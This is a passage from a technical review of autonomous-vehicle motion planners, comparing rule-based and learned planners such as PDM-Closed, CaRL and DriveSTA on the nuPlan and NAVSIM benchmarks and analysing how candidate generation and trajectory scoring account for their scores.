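The formula has no term for the truck, so the planner needs either a collision filter or a risk term. A risk term usually multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. The scorer can then treat a likely scrape with a traffic cone as less serious than a small chance of hitting a pedestrian, but someone has to decide how much discomfort or delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

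*Merit-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Scenarios* (Medina-Lee, Artuñedo and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that combines filters with weights. The planner draws curves from the car's current path to points along every lane it could reach. It discards curves that are too tight for the car or that pass through an occupied cell of a grid laid over the road, and gives the rest speed profiles that respect fixed acceleration limits. A merit function then ranks the remaining candidates by longitudinal comfort, lateral comfort, safety and utility. Cells near an obstacle have intermediate values, so a trajectory with more clearance gets a better safety rating. The penalty for straying into a neighbouring lane grows with every metre, up to three metres. In simulation and on an automated vehicle, changing the priorities among the four criteria changed the driving style,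 but the planner still kept to its built-in safety and comfort limits.

nuPlan's own score has the same structure as PDMS, with gates that multiply a weighted average. As Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe it, nuPlan has two further gates, for driving into oncoming traffic and for failing to make progress. The weights are 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

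These weights determine how much progress makes up for failing another check. Failing the comfort check lowers the score as much as losing 40 per cent of the progress, so a planner that maximises this score will swerve harshly if that gains it more than 40 per cent. A near miss lowers the score as much as losing all progress, so no gain in progress can outweigh it. If an engineer halved the weight on time to collision, a near miss would raise the score whenever it gained more than half of the progress. nuPlan also needs a progress gate, because a car that never moves passes the checks on time to collision, speed and comfort, and would score 69 out of 100 without the gate.

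### PDM-Closed step by step

PDM-Closed extends the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a car-following rule from 2000. IDM sets the car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead, s* a safety margin, a the maximum acceleration, and δ an exponent that controls how acceleration tapers off near the target speed. On an empty road the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. If the distance to the vehicle ahead shrinks to s*, the bracket becomes negative and the car brakes. The result depends heavily on these hand-set values. When Dauner and colleagues lowered a from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared, IDM's nuPlan score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

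Used alone, IDM follows the lane centre at one target speed. PDM-Closed turns it into a generator and puts a scorer on top:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline.
2. It forecasts every other road user's position for the next 8 seconds, assuming constant speed and direction.
3. It runs IDM at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit, each along the centreline and along lines 1 metre to either side. This gives 15 candidates, each 4 seconds long.
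4. It simulates how the car would follow each candidate, using the same controller settings and vehicle model as nuPlan.
5. It scores the simulated motions for traffic rules, progress and comfort, with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's.
6. It picks the highest-scoring candidate and extends it to 8 seconds, or makes an emergency stop if it expects a collision within 2 seconds.

The target speed mainly affects when the car reaches a given place, and the sideways offset affects how much room it leaves. On a street with a limit of 15 metres per second, the candidates have target speeds of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 metres per second. If a pedestrian is about to cross, the faster candidates might reach the crossing at the same moment as the pedestrian, while a slower one arrives after the pedestrian has left the lane. An offset of a metre can be enough to pass a badly parked car. Offsets also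 let the planner correct the car's position when the controller has let it drift off the intended path.

### What selection added on nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues tested the planner on 1,118 scenarios, with up to 100 from each of 14 types. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, PDM-Closed scored 93, IDM alone scored 76, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, the scores were 92, 77 and 72, in the same order.

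A hybrid version with an added neural network then won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The network altered only the part of the plan beyond 2 seconds, which nuPlan's controller does not use, so it raised a separate score for resembling the human driver without changing the driving. When Dauner and colleagues let a network of this kind alter the whole plan, the score in reactive traffic dropped from 92 to 58.

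Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, ran both planners again on the same scenarios and reported each check separately:

| Check | IDM, replayed traffic | PDM-Closed, replayed traffic | IDM, reactive traffic | PDM-Closed, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 88.6 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Drivable area | 93.6 | 99.6 | 93.0 | 99.5 |
| Time to collision | 78.9 | 93.3 | 81.6 | 93.8 |
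| Progress | 85.1 | 92.1 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| Comfort | 93.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 94.7 |
| Overall score | 75.6 | 92.8 | 77.3 | 92.1 |

Points lost to collisions fell from 11.5 to 1.9 in replayed traffic and from 10.8 to 2.1 in reactive traffic. Progress and comfort also improved, so the planner didn't become safer just by driving very slowly.

Critics can fairly object that PDM-Closed gets a high overall score because its scorer copies the test. Its designers knew which checks nuPlan would apply, whereas planners trained to imitate human drivers were optimised for something else. The objection is less convincing for collisions, because whether two cars overlap doesn't depend on the scorer's weights, and a five- or six-fold reduction is hard to explain as an artefact of the formula.

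It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from having a choice. Dauner and colleagues removed parts of the planner one at a time and measured the score in reactive traffic and the computing time:

| Version | Candidates | Score | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM alone | 1 | 77 | 27 ms |
| PDM-Closed | 15 | 92 | 91 ms |
| Without sideways offsets | 5 | 89 | 55 ms |
| Without different speeds | 3 | 88 | 64 ms |
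| Without forecasts | 15 | 86 | 90 ms |

Either kind of variety alone produces most of the improvement, so going from three or five candidates to 15 adds only three or four points. The forecasts add six points and take about a millisecond. But all of these versions have several candidates, and Dauner and colleagues did not report a planner that had only one candidate but kept the internal simulation and the emergency stop. Such a planner might score well above 77, so the 15-point gain is an upper estimate of what selection contributed.

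The full planner runs just fast enough to replan ten times a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per plan. Jaeger and colleagues measured 104 milliseconds on a different computer.

All of this assumes perfect perception. nuPlan takes the positions of road users from an offline system that can use later sensor data to correct earlier detections, which a moving car cannot do. The recordings also exclude heavy rain and night driving. To imitate detection errors, Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the positions, headings and sizes of road users, which lowered one learned planner's score from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1. They didn't test a planner that scores candidates, which might be more sensitive to noise because an error of half a metre can make its collision check treat a narrow but passable gap as closed.

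### When the forecasts are wrong

PDM-Closed does noticeably worse on safety in NAVSIM, even though it gets true positions there too. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, list its results on the standard test set next to those of DrivoR, a planner that has to work from sensor data:

| Check | PDM-Closed | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 94.6 | 99.1 |
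| Drivable area | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Time to collision | 89.9 | 96.9 |
| Comfort | 86.9 | 100 |
| PDMS | 89.1 | 94.6 |

PDM-Closed loses six times as many points to collisions as a planner that lacks its perfect information, probably because of its constant-velocity forecast. NAVSIM scores a whole four-second plan, so a wrong forecast for the third second counts in full, whereas in nuPlan the planner can correct it in a later cycle. DrivoR's scorer, which was trained on the evaluator's scores, can also learn that a car slowing down beside a side street will probably turn, while PDM-Closed expects that car to continue straight.

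On navhard, the more difficult test set, PDM-Closed scores slightly higher overall than DrivoR, 56.6 to 54.6, but it collides more often in both stages. Part of its lead comes from progress, which is measured relative to PDM-Closed, so it scores 100. Its weakest result is for consistency between successive plans, where it scores 36.0 in the first stage and 29.7 in the second, against 70.2 and 44.7 for DrivoR. Low consistency is to be expected from a planner that can jump from 40 to 80 per cent of the speed limit whenever two scores swap places.

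Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-ASSIST*, found a clearer sign that the forecasts are the weak point. They increased the number of candidates from 15 to 8,505 by also varying IDM's other settings, such as the following distance and the acceleration and braking limits. The results in replayed traffic were:

| Check | 15 candidates | 8,505 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.1 | 91.9 |
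| Time to collision | 93.1 | 62.9 |
| Comfort | 95.2 | 78.7 |
| Progress | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Overall score | 92.5 | 77.8 |

Sharan and colleagues suspect the constant-velocity assumption, and the results support them. The car made more progress but had far more near misses, as one would expect if the forecasts don't account for the vehicle ahead braking. That error rarely matters with the original 15 candidates, because they all keep IDM's standard gap of about 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead. The larger set includes trajectories that follow much more closely, and some of them score higher because they make more progress. An engineer who adds candidates to a planner like this would have to improve the forecasts first or include following distance in the score.

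### Can the planner tell when it will fail?

A planner that can detect when its candidates are poor could slow down early or hand over to another system. Sharan and colleagues tested whether PDM-Closed can detect this. For each scenario, they compared the lowest score the planner predicted for itself at any of the 150 steps with the final nuPlan score. They varied the threshold for raising an alarm and plotted the share of bad scenarios caught against the share of false alarms. They conclude that the planner can predict its poor results "relatively reliably".

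This is encouraging, but the test is lenient because the lowest predicted score may come from the last moment before a crash, when it's too late to act. A more useful test would measure how many seconds of warning the planner gets.

Sharan and colleagues used the alarm to trigger calls to GPT-3, a language model. Given a text description of the scene, GPT-3 suggested new settings, such as a wider offset or a longer following distance, and PDM-Closed used them to generate and score new trajectories. With up to four such attempts per step, the overall score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 in replayed traffic and from 91.8 to 92.2 in reactive traffic. The collision score rose by about 0.3 points in both, or around three of the 1,114 scenarios. When GPT-3 wrote the trajectory itself instead of suggesting settings, the overall score in replayed traffic fell to 90.1. Neither version was fast enough to run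 on a moving car, since even the smaller Llama 2 model took 3 seconds per request.

### Blocked lanes

PDM-Closed's offsets are at most a metre, so it can't get past a truck that blocks the whole lane. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempted lane changes often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes, and nuPlan penalises collisions heavily. The planner gives up some progress on obstructed roads to avoid those collisions, but nuPlan's ordinary scenarios contain few situations where it loses much progress this way.

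The interPlan benchmark adds such situations by modifying recorded nuPlan scenes to include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked vehicles and obstacles that the car can only pass by using the oncoming lane. In *AGENTS-LLM*, Yao, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran PDM-Closed on 50 of these scenes after widening its offsets to as much as 4 metres on either side. The widened planner scored 51.9, compared with 90.8 on the ordinary scenarios. It scored between 49.6 and 54.0 on versions of the scenes that language models recreated from written instructions.

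The result shows that wider offsets are not enough, but their benefit is unknown because Yao and colleagues don't report a result on interPlan with the original 1-metre offsets. One reason may be that each candidate holds a single offset for four seconds, while passing a truck requires the car to pull out, drive alongside and return. The planner has to build that maneuver from separate choices, each of which must score well when it is made. The forecasts may be another reason, since the car can't use the oncoming lane safely without a good prediction of where an approaching car will be several seconds later.

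The average also mixes crashes with standstills. In this version, the planner brakes and stays stopped if every candidate breaks a rule. nuPlan can score this as zero for lack of progress, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. A score of 51.9 therefore doesn't mean that the car crashed in half of the scenes, and a safety engineer would want crashes and standstills listed separately.

### More realistic traffic

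The other vehicles in a simulation also affect the result. Dauner and colleagues point out that replayed vehicles, which cannot react, behave too aggressively, while reactive ones are too passive and never leave the lane centre. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that the reactive vehicles use IDM, which may give an advantage to planners that make the same assumptions, such as PDM-Closed.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM vehicles that interact most with the planner's car by a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. These vehicles can edge around an obstacle, cut in or give way at a junction. Their times to collision also follow the recorded distribution much more closely, with about a quarter of IDM's deviation. Peng and colleagues tested each planner in both kinds of traffic, on randomly chosen scenes and on a set of unusually hard ones:

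| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

Peng and colleagues read these results as evidence that the old benchmark made rule-based planners look better than they are, and the ranking does reverse on hard scenes. The first two rows are more relevant to selection. PDM-Closed's lead over IDM stays at about 20 points on random scenes and shrinks from 13 to 10 on hard ones, so most of the gain from simulating, scoring and choosing remains when the traffic changes.

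PDM-Closed scores zero in 19 per cent of hard scenes with learned traffic, compared with 32 per cent for IDM, 21 per cent for PlanTF and 16 per cent for Diffusion-Planner. It fails outright about as often as PlanTF, but its overall score is 6 points lower because it does worse on the weighted checks. It scores above one half on every core check in only 47 per cent of hard scenes, against 67 per cent for PlanTF.

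The learned traffic may also be biased, in favor of planners that imitate human drivers. It imitates them too, so the traffic and planners such as PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner may each behave much as the other predicts. When Peng and colleagues replayed the human driver's own trajectory on the hard scenes, it scored 68.8 in IDM traffic and 85.9 in learned traffic. IDM traffic evidently biases scores against human-like driving, but learned traffic could bias them in its favor, and this experiment can't rule that out.

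### The same scorer on learned candidates

If the scoring is what makes PDM-Closed work, it should also help a planner with a neural generator. PLUTO provides a good test. Its network outputs several trajectories along with its own scores for them, and it can use either those scores or PDM-Closed's simulation and scoring to make the choice. Jaeger and colleagues ran both versions:

| Check | Own scores, replayed traffic | Rule-based scoring added, replayed traffic | Own scores, reactive traffic | Rule-based scoring added, reactive traffic |
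|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 95.8 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Not getting stuck | 98.6 | 99.5 | 87.7 | 98.6 |
| Progress | 89.4 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 86.1 |
| Comfort | 96.6 | 91.9 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Overall score | 88.7 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 89.7 |

In replayed traffic, the rule-based scoring recovered about half of the points PLUTO had lost to collisions. The overall gain was three times as large in reactive traffic, but hardly any of it came from fewer collisions. PLUTO got stuck in about 12 per cent of the reactive scenarios on its own, but in only 1.4 per cent with the added scoring. Its network had already generated trajectories that would have kept the car moving, but its own scoring, whose main fault was excessive caution, ranked them too low. The added scoring made the ride less comfortable in both kinds of traffic.

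The learned candidates were no better than the simple ones. PLUTO with rule-based scoring scored 0.2 points less than PDM-Closed in replayed traffic and 2.5 points less in reactive traffic, and it took 237 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. In these scenarios, fifteen variations on following the lane gave a hand-written scorer enough to choose from. The interPlan scenes suggest that they would not be enough on roads with more obstructions.

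### A planner without candidates overtakes it

A planner can also score well on nuPlan without comparing candidate trajectories. CaRL, which Jaeger and colleagues developed, does so with a small neural network that controls the car directly. It learned by reinforcement learning, driving in simulation and adjusting its behavior to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward was mainly the share of the route completed. A collision ended the run, while speeding, discomfort and near misses reduced the reward.

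After training for 500 million simulated steps, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, about 1.5 points below PDM-Closed in each. It needed only 14 milliseconds per cycle. Jaeger and colleagues then trained a second version for twice as long, with a reward that used nuPlan's weights for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1, beating PDM-Closed in both. GIGAFLOW, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, reached 93.8 in reactive traffic at about the same time.

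Jaeger and colleagues advise against using the second reward outside nuPlan. In the CARLA simulator, cars trained with it tended to stand still, because a stationary car gets the full score for speed, comfort and time to collision. The problem is smaller in nuPlan because the car starts each scenario at the recorded driver's speed and has to keep driving or brake.

Methods have little room left to improve on this benchmark. The recorded human trajectory scores 96.4 in replayed traffic if the simulated car follows it perfectly, and 93.5 with nuPlan's standard controller. The tuned version of CaRL already scores slightly above 93.5. It beats PDM-Closed mainly because it scores higher on progress (96.1 against 92.1 in replayed traffic) and gives a smoother ride. PDM-Closed still scores higher on avoiding at-fault collisions, with 98.1 against 97.2 in replayed traffic and 97.9 against 97.1 in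 reactive traffic.

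## How good the candidate sets are

Researchers can measure the best score available to a camera-based planner by running NAVSIM's evaluator on every candidate trajectory afterwards. For most recent planners, this best score averages between 98 and 100, roughly five points above the average score of the trajectories they pick.

### The best of the scorer's top choices

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveSuprim*, made this comparison for a planner that ranks a trajectory vocabulary. They took the scorer's top 1, 4, 16 or 256 candidates in each scene and let the evaluator find the best among them:

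| Candidates considered | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 86.5 | 96.2 | 91.9 |
| Top 4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Top 16 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Top 256 | 100 | 100 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 94.8 |

The best trajectory is often close to the top of the ranking. Choosing the best of the top 16 candidates, instead of the scorer's first choice, gains 4.2 of the 6.8 points that choosing the best of 256 would gain. This is a good reason to rank a shortlist a second time, as DriveSuprim does.

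Road departures are easier to fix this way than collisions. With four candidates, the points lost to leaving the road fall from 1.3 to 0.4, while those lost to collisions fall only from 1.0 to 0.6. One likely reason is that a scorer that fails to detect a vehicle overrates every trajectory that hits it, so all of its top four can hit that vehicle.

### Why the best candidates beat the human driver

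The best of 256 candidates scores 3.9 points more than the human driver. But the two tie on collisions and road departures, and the human driver does slightly better on time to collision. Yao and colleagues' table therefore doesn't support their claim that optimal selection can surpass human driving on safety-critical metrics.

The best candidate's whole lead over the human driver comes from progress. Both pass the two gates in practically every scene, so PDMS becomes a weighted average in which progress has a weight of 5/12. The best candidate scores 9.6 points higher on progress, which gives it a lead of 9.6 × 5/12 = 4.0 points in PDMS. In a scene where PDM-Closed could safely cover 20 metres, the best candidate covers about 19.4 and the human driver 17.5.

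Travelling two extra metres in four seconds may be an improvement, or the human driver may have held back for a reason that NAVSIM doesn't measure. The best of the top 16 is clearer evidence that a higher overall score doesn't always mean safer driving, because it beats the human driver by 1.3 points overall but does worse on all three safety checks.

Rao and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched for better alternatives to recorded human trajectories. In 55 per cent of the scenes where their search kept any alternatives, at least one scored higher than the human trajectory. Almost all human trajectories that scored below 95 lost points only on progress.

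### Better candidates can increase regret

That search was part of training DriveSTA, the planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*. Rao and colleagues bent each recorded trajectory smoothly forwards, backwards and sideways, and scored the results with the evaluator. They kept up to 32 distinct trajectories per scene that scored at least 95 and passed every safety check. These became extra training targets for the generator and for the second stage, which refines each of its 64 candidates. The following versions differ mainly in how that second stage learned:

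| Second stage | Best available | Picked | Regret | Zero-score rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the human trajectory only | 96.94 | 93.24 | 3.70 | 1.84% |
| Learns from one alternative per candidate | 99.77 | 94.75 | 5.03 | 1.89% |
| Learns from up to four alternatives per candidate | 99.56 | 94.87 | 4.69 | 2.31% |
| Same as above, without video and motion history | 99.55 | 93.94 | 5.61 | 2.92% |

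The second version has a third more regret than the first, but it picks better trajectories. The best available score rose by 2.8 points, and the score of the picked trajectory rose by about half as much. The first version has low regret partly because its scorer had less to gain from choosing well among the candidates, so comparing the two planners by regret alone would favor the worse one.

The best available score can rise without increasing regret. When Rao and colleagues added the extra targets to the first stage and left the scorer's training unchanged, the best available score rose from 99.29 to 99.78 and the picked score rose from 93.78 to 94.42. Regret fell slightly, from 5.51 to 5.36.

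Neither change made the planner noticeably safer. The zero-score rate went from 1.84 to 1.89 per cent in the second stage and from 2.16 to 2.15 per cent in the first. The extra points must have come from scenes where the planner already scored above zero. Most of them were probably for progress, since candidates that imitate a human driver also copy the human's pace.

The third version's average score is 0.12 points higher than the second's, but it scores zero in about 50 more of the 12,146 test scenes. Each row comes from a single training run, and Rao and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so chance could explain the difference in average score and perhaps some of the extra zeros.

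The fourth version omits the video features and motion history from the refiner and the scorer. The best available score stayed the same, but the picked score fell by almost a point. The planner still had good candidates but picked them less often.

### How many failures are the scorer's fault

The average best available score also limits how many scenes there can be in which every candidate fails. If every candidate scores zero in a share q of scenes, that average can't exceed 100 × (1 − q). The second version of DriveSTA has a best available score of 99.77, so q is at most 0.23 per cent, or about 28 scenes. The planner scores zero in about 230 scenes. In at least 200 of those, or nearly nine out of ten, the set contains a candidate that scores above zero, but the scorer doesn't choose it.

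These missed opportunities account for 1.7 to 1.9 of the 5.03 points of regret. The other three points or so come from picks that score above zero but lose points on progress, for near misses or, occasionally, for hitting a traffic cone. A scorer that eliminated every avoidable zero would remove little more than a third of the regret, although that third matters most for safety.

DriveSTA's picks average 94.75 out of 100, almost the same as the human driver's 94.8. The human driver loses about five points for driving too slowly by the evaluator's standard. The planner loses about as many, but more than a third of its loss comes from scenes where it crashes or leaves the road.

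### A wider set is not always a better one

Ang and colleagues tracked the candidates while training their planner, CLOVER, which starts from an existing design with 64 candidates. The first training stage teaches the generator to cover a wide range of high-scoring trajectories, and the second shifts it towards candidates that the scorer rates highly. Both stages change the generator as well as the scorer, so the results reflect whole planners rather than the effect of selection alone.

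| | Original planner | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 79.7 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| Picked | 93.69 | 94.13 | 94.43 |
| Best of the scorer's top 3 | 95.12 | 95.70 | 95.54 |
| Best of the scorer's top 6 | 96.03 | 96.60 | 96.25 |
| Best of all 64 | 99.33 | 99.76 | 99.39 |
| Regret | 5.64 | 5.63 | 4.95 |

(The paper also gives the final picked score as 94.48.)

The first stage improved the best candidate but made the average one worse, and the number of candidates scoring below 50 rose from 9 to 12 out of 64. The second stage reversed almost all of the improvement in the best available score, but the planner's picks still got better because regret, the gap between the best available score and the score of the chosen trajectory, fell by 0.7 points. That trade was worthwhile because the car drives only one of the 64 trajectories, so a good candidate helps only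 if the scorer picks it.

In the finished planner, the best of the scorer's top 8 candidates averages 96.6, and the best of its top 16 averages 97.3. A second scorer that considered only the top 16 could therefore recover at most 2.9 of the 5.0 points of regret. The other 2.1 points are available only from candidates that the first scorer ranked 17th or lower.

The original planner reached 99.33 with surprisingly little variety among its candidates. Its 64 candidates ended in only about eight places, counting endpoints within 2 metres of each other as one place, compared with 20 after the first stage and 14 after the second. NAVSIM evidently contains few scenes that call for an unusual maneuver. The same narrow set could do much worse on a street blocked by a truck, as PDM-Closed did in the interPlan scenes, and NAVSIM's average would not show this.

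### Scenes where every candidate leaves the road

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFuser*, counted the test scenes in which every candidate leaves the drivable area. When a generator started all 16 candidates from ordinary random noise, this happened in 143 scenes, or 1.2 per cent. They then grouped human trajectories into eight clusters and drew the starting noise from around each cluster, so that different candidates started closer to different kinds of driving. This cut the number to 58, still with 16 candidates. DiffusionDrive had 84 such scenes with 20 candidates.

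In MeanFuser's final version, a network combines the 16 candidates into a 17th trajectory rather than scoring them, and the car drives that trajectory. Including it reduced the number of scenes in which every trajectory left the road to 48, so in about ten scenes the network turned 16 trajectories that left the road into one that stayed on it. A plain average of the candidates scored 71.2, against 89.0 for the network's version, as one would expect if some candidates keep to the lane and others change lanes.

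Comparing these counts with how often the planners leave the road shows roughly how many departures are due to the candidates and how many to the choice among them. DiffusionDrive scores 96.2 on drivable area, which means it leaves the road in about 460 scenes. In 84 of those, every candidate left the road, so about 18 per cent of its departures are due to the candidates and the rest to the choice. For MeanFuser, the figures are 48 out of about 360, or 13 per cent.

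Wang and colleagues' counts leave out collisions. If half of the candidates in a scene leave the road and the other half hit a parked car, even a perfect scorer has nothing safe to choose, but they don't count the scene. The true number of scenes without an acceptable candidate must be at least as high as theirs, and could be much higher.

Few of these scenes are impossible to drive. For DriveSTA, Rao and colleagues searched 103,288 training scenes, and in all but 25 they found at least 256 different trajectories that scored 95 or more. Ten of those 25 began with conflicts that no later change of path could resolve, and in the other 15 the search ran out of attempts. The test scenes come from the same kind of recording, so when a NAVSIM planner has no acceptable candidate, the cause is almost always the generator.

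We can learn very little about real emergencies from that, though. NAVSIM's recordings come from drives in which the human driver didn't crash, so a good trajectory always existed. A collection of actual accidents would include more scenes in which even an ideal generator couldn't produce a safe trajectory.

### What a shortlist throws away

A trajectory vocabulary, by contrast, almost always contains a good trajectory, but the planner has to find it among thousands. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of keeping only a planner's 64 highest-ranked entries. The first three planners below share a vocabulary of 16,384 trajectories, and the other three generate 64 candidates for each scene.

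| Planner | Best of the full set | Best of the top 64 | Picked by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | 99.88 | 93.87 | 87.13 |
| GTRS | 99.88 | 96.42 | 90.93 |
| Hydra-MDP | 99.88 | 96.67 | 90.83 |
| iPad | 98.57 | 98.57 | 91.79 |
| RAP-DINO | 98.31 | 98.31 | 93.82 |
| DrivoR | 99.45 | 99.45 | 94.54 |

The full vocabulary is better than any of the generated sets, even though it is the same in every scene. Cutting it to 64 entries lowers its score by 3.2 to 6.0 points. After the cut, a perfect scorer choosing from ZTRS's shortlist would score lower than DrivoR does with an ordinary scorer.

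The three planners start with the same candidates, so only their ranking can explain why ZTRS loses almost twice as much as Hydra-MDP. Trajectories next to each other in the ranking are probably also close together on the road. If the scorer rates one of them too highly, it also rates its neighbours too highly, and the 64 places go to slight variations of the same bad trajectory. A neural generator's 64 candidates don't have to be the ones that a single scorer rates highest.

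In ZTRS, whether a loss is due to the candidates or the scorer also depends on which set counts as the candidates. Its picks score 12.8 points below the best entry in the vocabulary. It loses 6 of those points when it narrows the vocabulary to a shortlist and 6.7 when it picks from the shortlist. The best trajectory on the shortlist scores 93.9, so an engineer who added a second scorer at that point might blame the candidates for the shortfall, even though the first scorer had discarded better trajectories from the vocabulary.

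How closely a vocabulary has to cover the road depends on the scene. Rao and colleagues describe one in which the car has to stop and the range of high-scoring endpoints is only 30 centimetres wide. Moving the requested endpoint sideways by 5 centimetres lowered the PDMS from 100 to zero. The vocabulary's score of 99.88 suggests that it rarely misses such a narrow range. But a trajectory with only 5 centimetres to spare still gets full marks from the evaluator, even though it is a poor choice for a real car, which can't estimate its position or follow a path exactly.

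### Best-of-N scores that no car could reach

A "best-of-N" score is a fair result for a planner if the planner's own scorer used sensor data to choose the trajectory. If NAVSIM's evaluator chose it, using the recorded future and the evaluation scores, the number is an upper limit on what the planner could score with those candidates, though it can be mistaken for the planner's own result.

Letting the evaluator choose the trajectory raises the score substantially even when the set is small. In DriveSuprim's table, choosing among four candidates raises it from 91.9 to 94.5, which is about the difference between a good planner and one of the best on NAVSIM.

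Vision-language-action planners are an obvious place to check, because they can generate several answers by sampling again, and many have no separate scorer to choose between them. DriveSTA's comparison table lists AutoVLA at 89.1 and DriveVLA-W0 at 90.2. If the evaluator picked the best of four trajectories from a planner at that level, and the gain were as large as DriveSuprim's, the score would be around 92 or 93, and the planner would appear to have overtaken iPad without driving any better. Before comparing a best-of-N figure with ordinary scores, a reader should therefore check how the original paper chose the trajectory. Words such as "oracle" or "ground-truth score" there mean that the figure belongs with the best available scores.

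The main results for DriveSuprim, DriveSTA and CLOVER pass this check. All three use the evaluator to train their scorers, but at test time the trained scorer chooses a trajectory without it.

### Finding out what limits a planner

An engineer can diagnose a planner by saving all of its candidates on a few thousand test scenes and running the evaluator on every candidate. In scenes where the planner's choice scored zero, the generator needs work if every other candidate also scored zero, and the scorer needs work if at least one candidate scored well.

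For a planner with a trajectory vocabulary, the engineer should repeat the count of scenes with at least one good candidate before and after each scorer cuts the set. Any drop is the number of scenes in which that scorer removed every remaining good candidate.

By this test, the scorer is the main limit for most of the planners in this section. Poor candidates can explain at most 12 per cent of DriveSTA's zeros. iPad and RAP-DINO, with best available scores of 98.6 and 98.3, have more to gain from better candidates than the others, but they still lose several times as many points because their scorers don't pick the best candidate. The version of DriveSTA that learned only from human trajectories comes closest to a shortage of good candidates. It falls 3.1 points short of 100 because of its candidates and another 3.7 because of its scorer.

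But some of the regret that this test attributes to the scorer can't be removed. Suppose another car is waiting at a side road, and in half of such scenes it pulls out. Keeping speed scores 100 if the car stays and zero if it pulls out, while slowing down scores 80 either way. The best available score is calculated with the outcome known, so it averages 90 (100 when the car stays and 80 when it pulls out). A scorer that can't distinguish the two cases does best by always slowing down, which scores 80. Its regret is 10 points, even though it made the best decision possible with the information it had. To estimate how much of the regret is of this kind, an engineer has to check in each failure whether the danger was visible when the planner chose.

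The diagnosis also depends on NAVSIM's definition of good driving. In NAVSIM, traffic behind the car doesn't react when it brakes, being hit from behind usually carries no penalty, and driving at a human pace lowers the score by about five points. Choosing the highest-scoring of thousands of trajectories favours those that benefit from such gaps in the rules, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. A best available score of 99.88 therefore means that the vocabulary nearly always contains a trajectory that does well under NAVSIM's rules, but not necessarily one that a careful passenger would be happy with. The regret measured against that trajectory may partly come from a scorer ranking it lower for the same reasons a passenger would.

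## Learned scorers that judge candidates from camera images

Camera-based scorers learn to predict the evaluator's results from sensor data alone. Only the simulator that produces those results needs the exact map and the recorded future, and it finishes running before the planner starts driving.

### Learning from a simulator's labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, trained a planner this way and won the NAVSIM challenge with it. Hydra-MDP ranks a trajectory vocabulary using camera images and a LiDAR scan. Before training, a simulator runs every vocabulary trajectory through every training scene and records the result of each check. The network has a separate output, called a head, for each check. Each head learns to predict the simulator's result y with a number s between 0 and 1, and the training penalty for a prediction is

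−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

If a trajectory hits a parked van, y is 0 for the collision check. Predicting a 90 per cent chance of no collision gives a loss of 2.3, and predicting 10 per cent gives a loss of only 0.1. The network never receives the van's true position, so it can reduce this loss only by finding signs of the van in the sensor data.

Another head learns to imitate, by predicting which vocabulary trajectories are close to the human driver's. Hydra-MDP then drives the trajectory with the highest value of

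w₁ log S_im + w₂ log S_NC + w₃ log S_DAC + w₄ log(5 S_TTC + 2 S_C + 5 S_EP),

where S_im is the imitation score and the other scores are the predicted checks. Without the imitation term, and with the other weights at 1, this would rank candidates exactly as the PDMS formula does. Li, Wang and colleagues tried many combinations of weights. The best ones gave imitation a weight of only 0.01 to 0.1, compared with 0.1 to 1 for each safety gate and 1 to 10 for the last term.

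The imitation weight must be small because imitation scores vary widely. Suppose trajectory A resembles human driving so closely that its imitation score is 100 times that of B, but A has only a 50 per cent chance of staying on the road, against 99 per cent for B. If both weights are 1, A gains 4.6 from imitation and loses 0.7 on the road check, so the planner picks A. If the weights are 0.05 for imitation and 0.5 for the road check, A gains 0.23 and loses 0.34, so the planner picks B.

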